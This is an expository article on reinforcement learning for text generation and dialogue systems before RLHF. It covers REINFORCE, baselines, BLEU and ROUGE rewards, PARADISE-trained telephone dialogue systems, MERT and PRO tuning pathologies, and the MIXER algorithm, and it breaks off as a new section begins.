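# Reinforcement learning for text generation and dialogue before RLHF

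## How text generators were trained and scored, and what a reward adds

Text generation programs translate sentences, condense articles, caption photographs or reply in conversation. In the mid-2010s, the standard way to build one was to train a neural network to give high probability to the words people had written in example texts. In reinforcement learning, the program instead produces its own text, which is given a number called the reward, and training makes texts with high rewards more likely. The reward can come from an automatic score, a hand-written formula, a second network, success at a task or a person's rating. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes a language model using rewards from a second model fitted to human comparisons. The first language models trained this way date from 2019 and 2020. By then, researchers had already tried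 many other rewards on translators, summarisers, captioners and dialogue agents.

Most of them added the reward to imitation and did not replace it. Their reasons for wanting one lie in how imitation works.

### Next-word prediction

A neural text generator of this period wrote one word at a time. Given an input x (a German sentence, say, or the features of a photograph) and the words so far, it computed a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is the product of these word probabilities, a factorisation common to all the neural translation models that Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, surveyed:

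p(w₁ … wₙ | x) = p(w₁ | x) × p(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | x, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The last symbol is a special end-of-sentence mark, so the same probabilities also settle how long the text will be.

Maximum-likelihood training takes a human-written text and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so as to raise this product. In practice programmers minimise the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum with one term per word:

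L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | x, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

If the model gives the true next word a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. The model predicts each word from the true words before it, even if it would have written different ones. The loss depends only on the probability of the true next word, so if the reference continues with "mat", it makes no difference whether the model gives the remaining probability to "rug" or "dog".

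Generating text from a trained model requires a rule for choosing words from its probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at every step. It is fast, but it can miss the most probable text. Suppose a translation can open with "the" at probability 0.6 or with "a" at 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.4 after "the" and 0.9 after "a". Greedy decoding chooses "the" and produces a text with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, missing the one that starts with "a" and has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Beam search reduces such errors by keeping the k most probable partial texts at each step, extending each with its most likely next words, and keeping only the k most probable results. It is identical to greedy decoding when k = 1, but k = 2 is enough to keep both openings in this example and find the more probable text. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence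 Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, put the typical gain at one or two points on the standard translation score, with computation growing in proportion to k. Sampling instead draws each word at random according to its probability, so it gives different texts on different runs. This is undesirable in translation but essential when training by reward, because the model has to try alternatives.

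### Exposure bias and scheduled sampling

Under all three rules, the model's own output becomes its next input, whereas people wrote every prefix it saw in training. Ranzato and colleagues called this mismatch exposure bias, and it was the first motive for moving beyond maximum likelihood.

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) described how a wrong word early in the text can put the network into an internal state unlike any it reached in training. Its predictions there are poor, and the next mistake takes it further from its training states. Errors would accumulate even if the error rate stayed constant. With an independent 5 per cent chance of error at each word, only 36 per cent of twenty-word sentences would be free of errors. Exposure bias is the further claim that the error rate rises after a mistake.

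The proposed remedy, scheduled sampling, keeps the maximum-likelihood loss but changes the prefixes the network sees in training. Before each word, the training program randomly feeds the network either the true previous word or one drawn from the network's own predictions. The probability of using the true word starts near one, when the predictions are still close to noise, and falls on a fixed schedule. On a collection of captioned photographs, the method raised BLEU (an overlap score, here out of 100) from 28.8 to 30.6. A network that received its own words from the start of training reached only 11.2. A control that replaced true words with random words from the vocabulary scored 29.2, so a little of the gain may have come from noise in the input.

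Ranzato and colleagues objected that the method corrects the model's input but leaves the training target wrong. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk", the loss pushes it towards "I took a walk walk", because the fifth word of the reference is "walk". In the algorithm as stated in *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019), the prefix is a random mixture of true and sampled words, but the loss at each position still measures the probability of the true word for that position, whether or not it fits the prefix. Ranzato and colleagues admitted that it was unclear how much this matters in practice. In their trials of essentially the same procedure, the translation score rose from 17.74 to 20.12 and the captioning score from 27.8 to 28.16, while the score for writing headlines fell from 13.01 to 12.18.

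Computing a loss on text the model generates itself requires a way to score text that differs from the reference. Researchers already had scores for whole texts, which they used to compare finished systems.

### BLEU and ROUGE

Human judgement of generated text is slow. Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of an annual summarisation contest would take more than 3,000 hours. Automatic scores replaced most of that labour with counting. They also gave developers a second reason to use a reward, because developers trained their models on a word-by-word loss but reported results on a score for the whole output, which they had not used in training.

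BLEU counts n-grams, runs of n consecutive words. For each n from one to four it computes a precision: the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference translation. The counts are clipped, meaning that an n-gram earns credit at most as often as it appears in the reference. Against the reference "the cat sat on the mat", the output "the the the the the the" therefore has a one-word precision of 2/6 instead of 6/6. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty (BP):

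BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The penalty is 1 for an output longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the reference length and c is the output length. It is needed because precision alone favours short outputs. The fragment "the cat sat on" has four perfect precisions, but the penalty lowers its score to 0.61.

The false sentence "the cat sat on the dog" matches the reference in five of its six words, four of its five pairs, three of its four triples and two of its three runs of four. The product of 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3 is 1/3, whose fourth root is about 0.76. The length is right, so that is the score. The fair paraphrase "a cat was sitting on a rug" shares only "cat" and "on" with the reference. It has no matching pair, so one factor in the product is zero and the score is 0.

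Evaluators reduce this effect by pooling the counts over an entire test set before computing the precisions, so one sentence without matches lowers the score only slightly. A reward has to score a single output, so the zero has its full effect unless the designer smooths the formula.

ROUGE is a family of scores for summaries. ROUGE-N measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the output, while BLEU measures precision. For the two cat sentences, ROUGE-1 gives 5/6 and 2/6, and ROUGE-2 gives 4/5 and 0, the same ranking as BLEU. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Lin showed how this can help, using the reference "police killed the gunman". The outputs "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" report opposite events but have equal ROUGE-2 scores, since each shares only the pair "the gunman"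 with the reference. ROUGE-L gives them 3/4 and 2/4 respectively. However, it also gives 2/4 to "the gunman police killed", the same score as the sentence in which the gunman does the killing.

Lin tested ROUGE scores by correlating them with human judgements of how much of a reference summary's content each system had covered. The comparison used each system's average over many summaries, with between 6 and 18 systems in each contest. This evidence supports using ROUGE to rank systems built to imitate people. It is much weaker support for trusting the score of a single summary, and it doesn't show what happens when a system trains on the score directly. Metric gaming is when the score rises without the improvement in quality it was meant to measure.

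Training on BLEU or ROUGE is also technically difficult because neither provides a usable gradient. Neural networks learn by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change in the weights most improves the objective. Such a change shifts the word probabilities slightly, but greedy decoding usually still produces the same words, so the score stays the same until a word changes, and then it jumps.

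### Generation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning removes the obstacle by averaging over the texts that the model might produce. Ranzato and colleagues set out the correspondence. The state is the input together with the words written so far. An action is the choice of the next word. The policy is the generator itself, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each action, and the reward arrives once, at the end of the text. (In a dialogue system the action may be an entire reply and the reward may come at the end of the conversation.) Training tries to raise the expected reward

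J = Σ p(y | x) r(y)

where y runs over all possible texts and r(y) is the reward of each. Because J depends on the probabilities, it changes smoothly with the weights even when r is a count.

The sum itself is far out of reach. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words there are between 10⁴⁰ and 10¹²⁰ possible texts. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave a way round it, a family of algorithms that he called REINFORCE. The derivation is short. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so the gradient of the expected reward is

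∇J = Σ r(y) ∇p(y | x)

The derivative of a logarithm is ∇log p = ∇p / p, which means that ∇p can be rewritten as p ∇log p. Substituting,

∇J = Σ p(y | x) r(y) ∇log p(y | x)

The right-hand side is now an average of r(y) ∇log p(y | x), weighted by the model's own probabilities, so it can be estimated from samples. The program draws one text from the model, obtains its reward, and moves the model's weights in the direction r(y) ∇log p(y | x). Any single step may be misleading, but on average the steps follow the gradient of the expected reward.

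The term ∇log p(y | x) is the direction that maximum-likelihood training would take if y were a human-written text. REINFORCE therefore trains the model to imitate its own output, with each update scaled by the reward. Ranzato and colleagues describe the sampled word as a surrogate target. This addresses both reasons for leaving maximum likelihood, because the prefixes are the model's own and the objective is a score for the whole text. The algorithm uses only the value of r, never its derivative, so r can be a customer's star rating as well as a formula.

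The drawback is that every word in the text receives the same reward, since log p(y | x) is a sum over the words. A bad ending therefore lowers the reward for a good opening. Williams reported that REINFORCE was generally slow even when it succeeded, and that the version with one reward at the end was especially slow for this reason.

### The baseline

Overlap scores are never negative, so using them directly as the reward makes every sampled text more likely, or leaves it unchanged if it scores zero. Good texts only get a larger update than bad ones. The usual correction subtracts a reference value b, called the baseline, from the reward, so that ∇log p is multiplied by r(y) − b. Texts that score above the baseline then become more likely, and texts that score below it become less likely.

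Subtracting b leaves the average update unchanged. On average, the subtracted term is b × Σ p ∇log p, which equals b × Σ ∇p, or b times the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. This proof assumes that b does not depend on the output being scored, but b may depend on the input, past rewards or the words already written. Ranzato and colleagues, for example, trained a small linear predictor to estimate the coming reward from the network's internal state at each word.

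To see what the baseline does, suppose a model assigns outputs A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The baseline is the mean reward, 0.12 + 0.15 + 0.09 = 0.36. Suppose the model computes its probabilities by giving each output an internal score and normalising the scores with a softmax. When the model draws an output, that output's own score changes by (reward − baseline) × (1 − probability), where the baseline is zero if none is used.

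| Output | Probability | Reward | Push on its own score when drawn, no baseline | The same, baseline 0.36 | Average push over all draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.080 | −0.064 | −0.096 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.350 | +0.098 | +0.042 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.810 | +0.486 | +0.054 |

Without the baseline, drawing A, the worst output, makes A more likely. A still becomes less likely on average, because drawing B or C lowers its probability by more than drawing A raises it. But A is also the output drawn most often, so a run of unlucky draws can move the model towards it. The chance that the first five draws are all A is about 8 per cent if the probabilities stay fixed, and higher in practice because each draw of A makes the next more likely. With the baseline, drawing A makes A less likely. The last column is the same under both schemes, as follows from the algebra, but the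 baseline reduces the variance of the updates to about a fifth.

Williams described the unlucky case as a biased random walk that can end at the inferior output even though each step moves in the right direction on average. He also noted that the mean reward is not the baseline with the least variance. In the three-output case, the least-variance baseline is about 0.51, which would slightly discourage even B. However, this baseline is harder to estimate than the mean, and the simulations available to Williams suggested that using it would speed up learning only slightly.

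A baseline makes learning steadier but does not correct errors in the reward. If a translation model trained with BLEU as its reward samples both of the earlier cat sentences, and the baseline is 0.4, the false sentence becomes more likely because its score of 0.76 is above the baseline. The fair paraphrase becomes less likely because its score of 0 is below it. Both changes follow from the algorithm's design.

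### Why training starts from imitation

REINFORCE can learn only from texts that the model actually produces. In the three-output example, the model draws C, the best choice, one time in ten, so there is a 35 per cent chance that it never draws C in ten tries. A network with random weights, choosing among 10,000 words at each of twenty positions, will almost never write anything that deserves a reward. Ranzato and colleagues tried to train a network from random weights and could not get it to converge in a reasonable time.

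Maximum-likelihood training gives REINFORCE a better starting point than a random model. Ranzato and colleagues compared the two starting points by perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step. A language model trained on one of their datasets had a perplexity of 50, against about 10,000 for a random model. Their algorithm, MIXER, therefore began with maximum-likelihood training, then applied REINFORCE to the last few words of each text and gradually extended it towards the beginning. Starting from a trained model narrows the search to plausible sentences, but REINFORCE does not keep the model near them once it is training on the reward, and some later systems added a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

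## Spoken dialogue systems trained on user satisfaction

The telephone dialogue systems of the late 1990s could learn from a reward without first imitating people, because they used prewritten sentences instead of composing their own. They let callers look up train times or listen to email by voice. A speech recogniser turned the caller's words into text, a dialogue manager chose the next move, and a synthesiser read out a sentence written by a designer, with details such as a town or a time filled in. The manager had only a few moves to choose from. It could ask an open or a narrow question, confirm the recognised words or carry on, or offer help. If the designers chose these options carefully, even a system that picked among them at random held a sensible conversation.

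Designers of spoken dialogue systems lacked a reward. A telephone call has no reference text, and a caller may find the conversation exasperating even if it ends with the right answer. The designers therefore collected ratings from callers and fit a formula to predict them, more than twenty years before the first language models tuned by RLHF.

### PARADISE

*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) began by comparing two train-timetable systems. System A asked callers to confirm each detail. System B repeated what it had understood in its next question, so that callers could object if they heard the wrong city. System A completed more calls but took about twice as many turns, and it was unclear which difference mattered more to callers.

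The method begins with test calls in which people carry out set tasks and then fill in a satisfaction survey. Researchers measure success at the task by listing the details that caller and system had to exchange, such as the departure city and the train time, and comparing them with an answer key. The measure is the kappa coefficient:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of details that match the key, and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. If 79.5 per cent match and chance would give 7.9 per cent, κ is 0.78. Correcting for chance makes scores on easy and hard tasks comparable.

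The researchers also count the costs of each call, such as its length or the number of utterances spent repairing misunderstandings. They convert every measure to standard deviations from its mean, written N below, and use linear regression to find the weights that best predict the satisfaction scores:

Performance = α N(κ) − Σ wᵢ N(cᵢ)

Walker and colleagues illustrated this with invented data for sixteen callers. The regression gave task success a weight of 0.40 and repairs 0.78. Length was left out because it largely duplicated repairs. System A's task success was 0.24 standard deviations above the mean, which added 0.10 to its score, but its repairs were 0.69 above the mean, which subtracted 0.54. System A scored −0.44 overall and System B scored +0.44, although B had completed the task less well.

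Walker and colleagues pointed out that once the weights are known, nobody has to collect further ratings. The formula can then score any number of new calls, which makes it usable as a reward. They also warned against applying a formula to other systems or tasks. According to *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), later tests on three real systems partly supported this warning. Predictions were much better for a train-timetable system than for a voice-dialling one, and the method could not distinguish between groups of users. By 2021, when the review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* appeared, researchers used PARADISE mainly as a reference point for newer methods.

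### An email reader trained on the formula

Walker's *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (2000) used such a formula to train ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the telephone. ELVIS could lead the caller with narrow questions or wait for requests. It also had three ways of summarising a folder and three of responding when several messages matched a request. For training, 73 people made three calls each while ELVIS chose among these strategies at random.

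The regression on their survey scores produced this reward:

Performance = 0.27 × completion + 0.54 × recognition − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections

Completion is whether the caller reported finishing the task. In earlier work, this report had predicted satisfaction better than an objective check. Recognition measures how much of the caller's meaning the system understood. Interruptions are the share of utterances at which the caller cut in, and rejections are the share at which the system failed to understand. The formula explained 39 per cent of the variation in satisfaction, and about as much on calls not used to fit it.

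The positive weight on rejections is odd because, of two otherwise equal calls, the one with more failures to understand gets the higher score. Walker did not comment on this. A likely cause is that the recognition score already took rejections into account, so the regression split one effect between two overlapping measures. Such a weight does little harm in a description of past calls, but in a reward it encourages rejections. ELVIS had few ways to increase its reward through rejections, because its response to them was fixed. The share of rejections was 5 per cent both before and after training.

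To learn from the scores, Walker reduced each moment of a call to one of 18 states, defined by facts such as whether the caller wanted to read or to summarise. The logs of the 219 calls showed how often each move in each state led to each next state. The value Q of making move a in state s then follows from

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the observed frequency of the next state s′, and the maximum is over the moves available there. The reward R is zero until the call ends, when it is the formula's score. A program recalculates all the values until they settle, and the policy is the move with the highest value in each state. Unlike REINFORCE, this method fills in a table, which works only if the states are few and recur often.

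The resulting policy led callers with narrow questions, read out the first matching message at once and kept summaries short. Six new people made 18 calls to this version, and mean satisfaction rose from 27.5 to 31.7 out of a possible 40 (p = 0.047). Satisfaction was measured by survey rather than predicted by the formula, so the gain was more than a better fit to the reward, though it rests on six people. About a third of the gain came from the narrow questions alone, since the training calls that used them already averaged 28.9. The calls also grew longer, from 20 caller turns to 26, and the formula had no term for length. Walker conceded that an experiment of this size could have compared the strategies without reinforcement learning.

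### Better completion without happier callers

Walker had rejected task completion as a reward for ELVIS because callers could finish the tasks under any of the strategies. In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Singh, Litman and colleagues used task completion as the reward for NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey, and measured satisfaction separately. NJFun had to find out what kind of activity the caller wanted, where, and at what time of day. The reward was +1 if its database search exactly matched the caller's assigned task on all three, and −1 otherwise.

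NJFun represented each point in a call by seven features, including how confident the recogniser was and whether there had been trouble earlier. This gave 62 states. In 42 of them, NJFun had a choice of two moves, so there were 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies. Some of these choices were between an open and a narrower question, and the others were between confirming and carrying on. For training, 54 people made 311 calls in which NJFun made every choice at random. Training used the same kind of value table as for ELVIS. Another 21 people made 124 calls to test the resulting policy.

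The learned policy opened with "How may I help you?", moved to narrower questions if that failed, and mostly confirmed details when the recogniser's confidence was low. Task completion rose from 52 to 64 per cent, but the increase fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

| Measure | Range | Training calls | Test calls | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion (the reward) | −1 to 1 | 0.048 | 0.274 | 0.059 |
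| Completion with partial credit | −1 to 3 | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Details recognised | 0 to 3 | 2.48 | 2.67 | 0.038 |
| Caller's verdict (bad, so-so, good) | −1 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| "Easy to find the place" | 1 to 5 | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| "Knew what I could say" | 1 to 5 | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 |
| "NJFun understood" | 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| "Would use regularly" | 1 to 5 | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

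The measures computed from the logs improved, including a gain of twelve percentage points in completion, but none of the callers' five ratings changed significantly and three fell slightly. With 21 test users, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change in satisfaction. Callers gave fewer very good ratings as well as fewer very bad ones, and Singh and colleagues had no firm explanation for this.

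The change in task completion also differed between new and practised callers. On each person's last four tasks, completion rose from 46 to 69 per cent. On the first two, when callers were still new to NJFun, it fell from 66 to 55 per cent, though this drop was not significant. Because everyone was asked to do six tasks, practised callers supplied most of the training data, and a policy that suited them could raise the average while serving newcomers worse.

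The value table was also too optimistic. Its estimate of the learned policy's average reward was 0.534, equivalent to 77 per cent completion, but the test callers achieved 64 per cent. Some shortfall is expected when a program uses estimates from 311 calls to pick the best of trillions of policies, because it tends to pick one whose estimates are too high by chance.

### Cobot and the habits of volunteer raters

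Both telephone studies recruited people and gave them tasks, whereas *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) took its reward from whoever was present. Its program, Cobot, ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world whose users talked and acted by typing. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could propose a topic, quote a newspaper, comment on the mood of the room, introduce two users, start one of two kinds of roll call (a word game), or stay silent. Users could type commands to reward or punish it, and Cobot also counted a hug or a spank as a weaker signal. It learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of those in the room, so that no single user could dictate its behaviour.

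Over five months in 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards or punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. The average reward fell, but Isbell and colleagues gave two reasons not to consider this a failure. Users' tastes drifted, since a novelty that first amused them could later irritate them. Users satisfied with Cobot's behaviour also stopped bothering to reward it.

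The most active trainer, known as User M, supplied 594 of the feedback events and clearly liked roll calls. Cobot's policy for this user came to choose roll calls with probability 0.99, and its behaviour shifted towards them whenever User M was in the room. Yet User M gave feedback less often over time. The score fell while the behaviour came closer to what the user had asked for, which is the reverse of metric gaming.

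Most users gave too little feedback for Cobot to learn anything definite. Of the 254 users, 218 gave twenty or fewer rewards and punishments, and the policies Cobot learned for them stayed close to random choice. Some feedback was also applied to the wrong action. Cobot still answered questions and chatted when users addressed it, and if a user rewarded one of those replies, the program applied the reward to whichever of the nine actions it had last taken.

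### Asking for a rating only when uncertain

In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) tried to reduce both the number of ratings and the damage from careless ones. Their telephone system gave information about roughly 150 restaurants in Cambridge. It chose among 20 moves, and templates still supplied the wording. Each call earned 20 points if it succeeded and lost one point per turn, so a successful call of eight turns scored 12 and a failed one −8.

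The difficulty was deciding what counted as success. An objective check requires knowing what the caller wanted, and the operators of a public service do not have that information. Callers' own reports were unreliable even in experiments, where someone told to get a phone number and an address might forget the address and still report success. Earlier researchers had kept only the calls on which the caller's report and the objective check agreed. In this experiment, that meant collecting about 700 calls to obtain 500 usable ones.

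Su and colleagues trained a model to predict a call's success while the system was taking calls. A neural network condensed each conversation into 64 numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are, compared the call with those already rated and computed the probability that the caller would report success. The system asked callers for ratings more often at first. Later, it asked only when this probability was between 0.15 and 0.85, and otherwise used the model's prediction as the reward. The model also allowed for random errors in the ratings, which limited the influence of any one careless answer.

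In three training runs of 850 calls each, the system asked for a total of 454 ratings. Between calls 500 and 850, 90.9 per cent of callers reported success, against 87.1 per cent for a version that asked every caller and treated every answer as correct. The difference was statistically significant, though the two versions had been level between calls 400 and 500. The number of ratings understates the data required, because the network that condensed the conversations had already been trained, without ratings, on 8,565 earlier calls.

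The model was biased towards classifying calls as successful. In the 2,096 calls for which it supplied the reward, callers reported 204 failures, and it recognised only 52 per cent of them. Roughly 98 failed calls therefore earned the 20 points for success. The model supplied the reward only when it was confident, so asking callers when it was uncertain could not catch these errors. Su and colleagues attributed the bias to the policy's improvement, which made failures rarer and left the model with fewer examples of them to learn from.

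### From choosing moves to writing sentences

These projects collected judgements on a sample of outputs, fitted a model to them, and used the model to score the rest, as RLHF later did. Su and colleagues wrote that people are better at relative judgements than at absolute scores, and cited a 2012 experiment in which users ranked pairs of dialogues. They thought the approach too costly for real applications, but RLHF later depended on such comparisons.

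NJFun's learning method did not carry over to generators that write word by word. Its 311 training calls gave about 155 trials of each possible opening, enough to estimate what usually followed. A word-by-word generator almost never returns to the same state, so a table of values is useless. The old formulas also could not be used to assess wording, because recognition accuracy and interruptions can be the same for two replies of very different quality. Researchers who built chatbots that write their own sentences therefore had to find other rewards.

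Designers also lost control over the system's options when generators began choosing every word. Earlier, even when the reward for ELVIS favoured rejections or the success model counted failed calls as successes, the worst available policy was a tiresome sequence of sentences that a person had written and checked. A generator that chooses every word can produce text unlike anything the raters saw, and a reward fitted to their judgements has no data on such text.

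## Translation and headline systems trained on BLEU and ROUGE

Translation researchers could compute a reward without surveying anyone. Their example sentences came with human translations, so they could score a system's output automatically with BLEU, the word-overlap measure described earlier. By 2003 they were using BLEU to tune a few parameters in systems that ranked existing candidate translations. In 2015 Ranzato and colleagues used BLEU and the summarization score ROUGE to train whole neural networks that generate text word by word.

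### Minimum error rate training

The translation systems of the early 2000s pieced sentences together from phrases found in bilingual texts. For each foreign sentence f, the program assembled many candidate translations and ranked each candidate e by a weighted sum:

score(e) = λ₁h₁(e, f) + λ₂h₂(e, f) + … + λₘhₘ(e, f)

Each h is a feature of the candidate, such as how often its phrases translate those of the original, its probability under a language model, or its number of words. The weights λ determine how much each feature counts. In *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, Och (2003) proposed a method, known as MERT, that searches for the weights whose top-ranked candidates get the best BLEU on a set of tuning sentences.

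BLEU has no usable gradient here either, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the top candidate, and therefore BLEU, unchanged. Och's line search uses this. If all the weights but one stay fixed, each candidate's score is a straight line in the remaining weight, γ. Suppose one sentence has three candidates, with scores A = 5 + γ, B = 4 + 2γ and C = 1 + 3γ. A ranks first while γ is below 1, B between 1 and 3, and C above 3. BLEU can change only at 1 and 3, so trying one value from each of the three intervals is enough to find the best γ. With thousands of sentences, the program collects all the crossing points and recalculates BLEU for each interval between them. It then searches along another line.

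The new weights may favour translations that were not among the original candidates. The system therefore translates the tuning sentences again, adds the new candidates to the old lists and repeats the search.

Och also tuned a system on several different scores in turn and tested each version on all of them. In general, each version did best on the score it was tuned on. Human readers tended to prefer systems tuned on BLEU to those tuned on word-edit counts such as TER, even though TER agreed well with human judgement when used to compare finished systems. A score that is good for judging systems is therefore not always the best one to train on.

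MERT could do only limited damage. It changed which candidate came first, but every candidate still consisted of phrases taken from real translations.

### Translations that came out too short or too long

MERT also worked with only a handful of weights. As researchers added more features, hundreds of thousands in some systems, they needed other tuning methods. A popular one, pairwise ranking optimisation (PRO), draws 5,000 random pairs of candidate translations for each sentence and discards those whose scores differ by 0.05 or less. It keeps the 50 pairs with the largest differences and adjusts the weights so that the better candidate in each pair ranks higher.

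PRO needs to score individual sentences, but ordinary BLEU gives zero to any candidate that shares no four-word sequence with a reference translation. PRO uses a smoothed version, BLEU+1, which adds one to both the match count and the total count in each n-gram precision. *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations* (Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel, 2012) investigated why systems tuned this way produced translations that were too short.

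The smoothing was part of the cause. Adding a match effectively assumes that the reference is one word longer, but the brevity penalty still uses the original length, so BLEU+1 penalizes short outputs relatively less than BLEU does. The smoothing can also favour short outputs directly. A five-word output contains two four-word runs, and if neither matches the reference, BLEU+1 gives it a four-word precision of 1/3. An eight-word output contains five such runs, and if none of them match, it gets 1/6.

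Scoring sentences separately also contributed to short translations. BLEU pools its counts over a set of sentences, so a translation that is a word too long can offset one that is a word too short. When each sentence has its own score and being slightly short lowers that score less than being slightly long, tuning favours slightly short translations for every sentence, and the small differences add up.

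Nakov and colleagues swapped the scores between tuning methods to separate the effect of the score from that of the method. They used Arabic–English test material with four reference translations per sentence, and recorded talks with one reference, tuning on one set of talks and then on another. The table gives the ratio of translation length to reference length on the tuning sentences. MIRA, another tuning method, updates the weights after each sentence but normally calculates BLEU over a running collection of sentences.

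| Method | Score used in tuning | Four references | Talks | Talks, sets swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERT | BLEU over many sentences | 0.997 | 1.005 | 1.003 |
| PRO | BLEU+1 per sentence | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| PRO | BLEU over many sentences | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MIRA | BLEU over many sentences | 1.006 | 1.002 | 0.998 |
| MIRA | BLEU+1 per sentence | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.974 |

PRO produced translations of the right length when it used pooled BLEU, and MIRA produced short ones when it used BLEU+1. The score was therefore the main cause of the short translations, but PRO's were shorter than MIRA's on the same score, so PRO's way of selecting pairs may also have contributed. A simple fix was to also add one to the reference length in the brevity penalty. On the swapped talks, this raised the length ratio from 0.952 to 0.991 and BLEU on new sentences from 26.45 to 27.10.

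On the first set of talks, PRO's translations of the tuning sentences had a higher average sentence-level BLEU, the score PRO optimizes, than MERT's (32.03 against 31.63). Their pooled BLEU was lower (26.96 against 27.24).

A year later, the same researchers reported in *A Tale about PRO and Monsters* (Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel, 2013) that tuning PRO on long sentences could lower BLEU on new text by several points. The "monsters" were extremely long candidates with very low BLEU+1 scores. PRO keeps the pairs with the largest score differences, and a monster differs greatly from almost any other candidate, so these pairs can crowd out comparisons between plausible translations. In 2012 the researchers had expected such pairs to teach the system that shorter is better, but *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation* (Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel, 2015) listed pathologically long translations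 among PRO's known faults. The remedies included limiting length and score differences, and choosing the 50 pairs at random.

Both faults came from how the training signal was derived from BLEU, and developers could detect them because BLEU fell on new text. They would have had no such warning if BLEU had risen while the translations became worse to read.

### How MIXER extended the reward backwards

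A neural generator has millions of weights, far too many for a line search, and they determine the probability of every word rather than rank a list of finished candidates. REINFORCE, the sampling method described earlier, can train such a network on BLEU or ROUGE, but Ranzato and colleagues never got it to converge from random weights.

On the headline task, a model choosing words at random would almost never earn a reward. The reward was ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, and the vocabulary had 6,828 words. A random ten-word headline contains nine pairs, and so does a ten-word reference, so the chance that any pair matches is about 81 in 6,828², or one in 576,000. Unsmoothed BLEU would be above zero even less often. The training set had 179,414 headlines, so a full pass through it would most likely produce no reward above zero, and the updates would then carry no information about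 which words to prefer.

MIXER, the algorithm that Ranzato and colleagues proposed, avoids this by making the problem small at first:

1. It trains the network by maximum likelihood for 20 or 25 passes through the data.
2. For the next five passes, it continues maximum-likelihood training on all but the last two or three words of each text. The network samples those last words itself, and REINFORCE trains them on the score of the finished text.
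3. It moves the boundary back by another two or three words, trains for five more passes, and repeats this until REINFORCE covers the whole text.

For translations of up to 25 words, moving the boundary back three words at a time takes eight or nine stages, or 40 to 45 passes. The gradual schedule helps most at the start. If a trained model chooses between about 50 words at each step, it has 2,500 likely two-word endings but about 10¹⁷ likely ten-word headlines. The true opening words also guarantee some overlap with the reference, so differences in the reward come from the few words the network is learning to choose. By the time it has to write the opening too, it has practised finishing the text. Combining the two losses without moving the boundary gradually did not get training started from random weights.

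Ranzato and colleagues tested MIXER on three tasks: writing a headline from the first sentence of a news article, translating German subtitles of TED talks into English (about 153,000 training sentences), and captioning photographs (about 80,000 training images with five human captions each). They compared it with maximum likelihood, scheduled sampling, and a method of their own that fed the network a weighted blend of its most probable words. All scores below come from greedy decoding.

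| Task and score | Maximum likelihood | Scheduled sampling | Blended words | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 12.78 | 16.22 |
| German–English, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 17.77 | 20.73 |
| Captions, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 26.42 | 29.16 |

MIXER had the best score on every task, but the source of its gain seems to differ between tasks. Scheduled sampling and blended words both expose the network to its own predictions while keeping a word-by-word loss. Neither helped on headlines, so MIXER's gain of 3.21 points there probably came from training on ROUGE. In translation, scheduled sampling alone gained 2.38 points, compared with MIXER's 2.99, so most of the improvement did not require a reward.

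Beam search improved every method, including MIXER. But on two of the three tasks, MIXER with greedy decoding beat the other methods even when they used beam search. It was also at least ten times faster than a maximum-likelihood model using beam search with ten partial texts.

### Higher ROUGE and lower BLEU

MIXER accepts any score as its reward, so Ranzato and colleagues could train headline generation models on either ROUGE-2 or BLEU and evaluate each model on both metrics.

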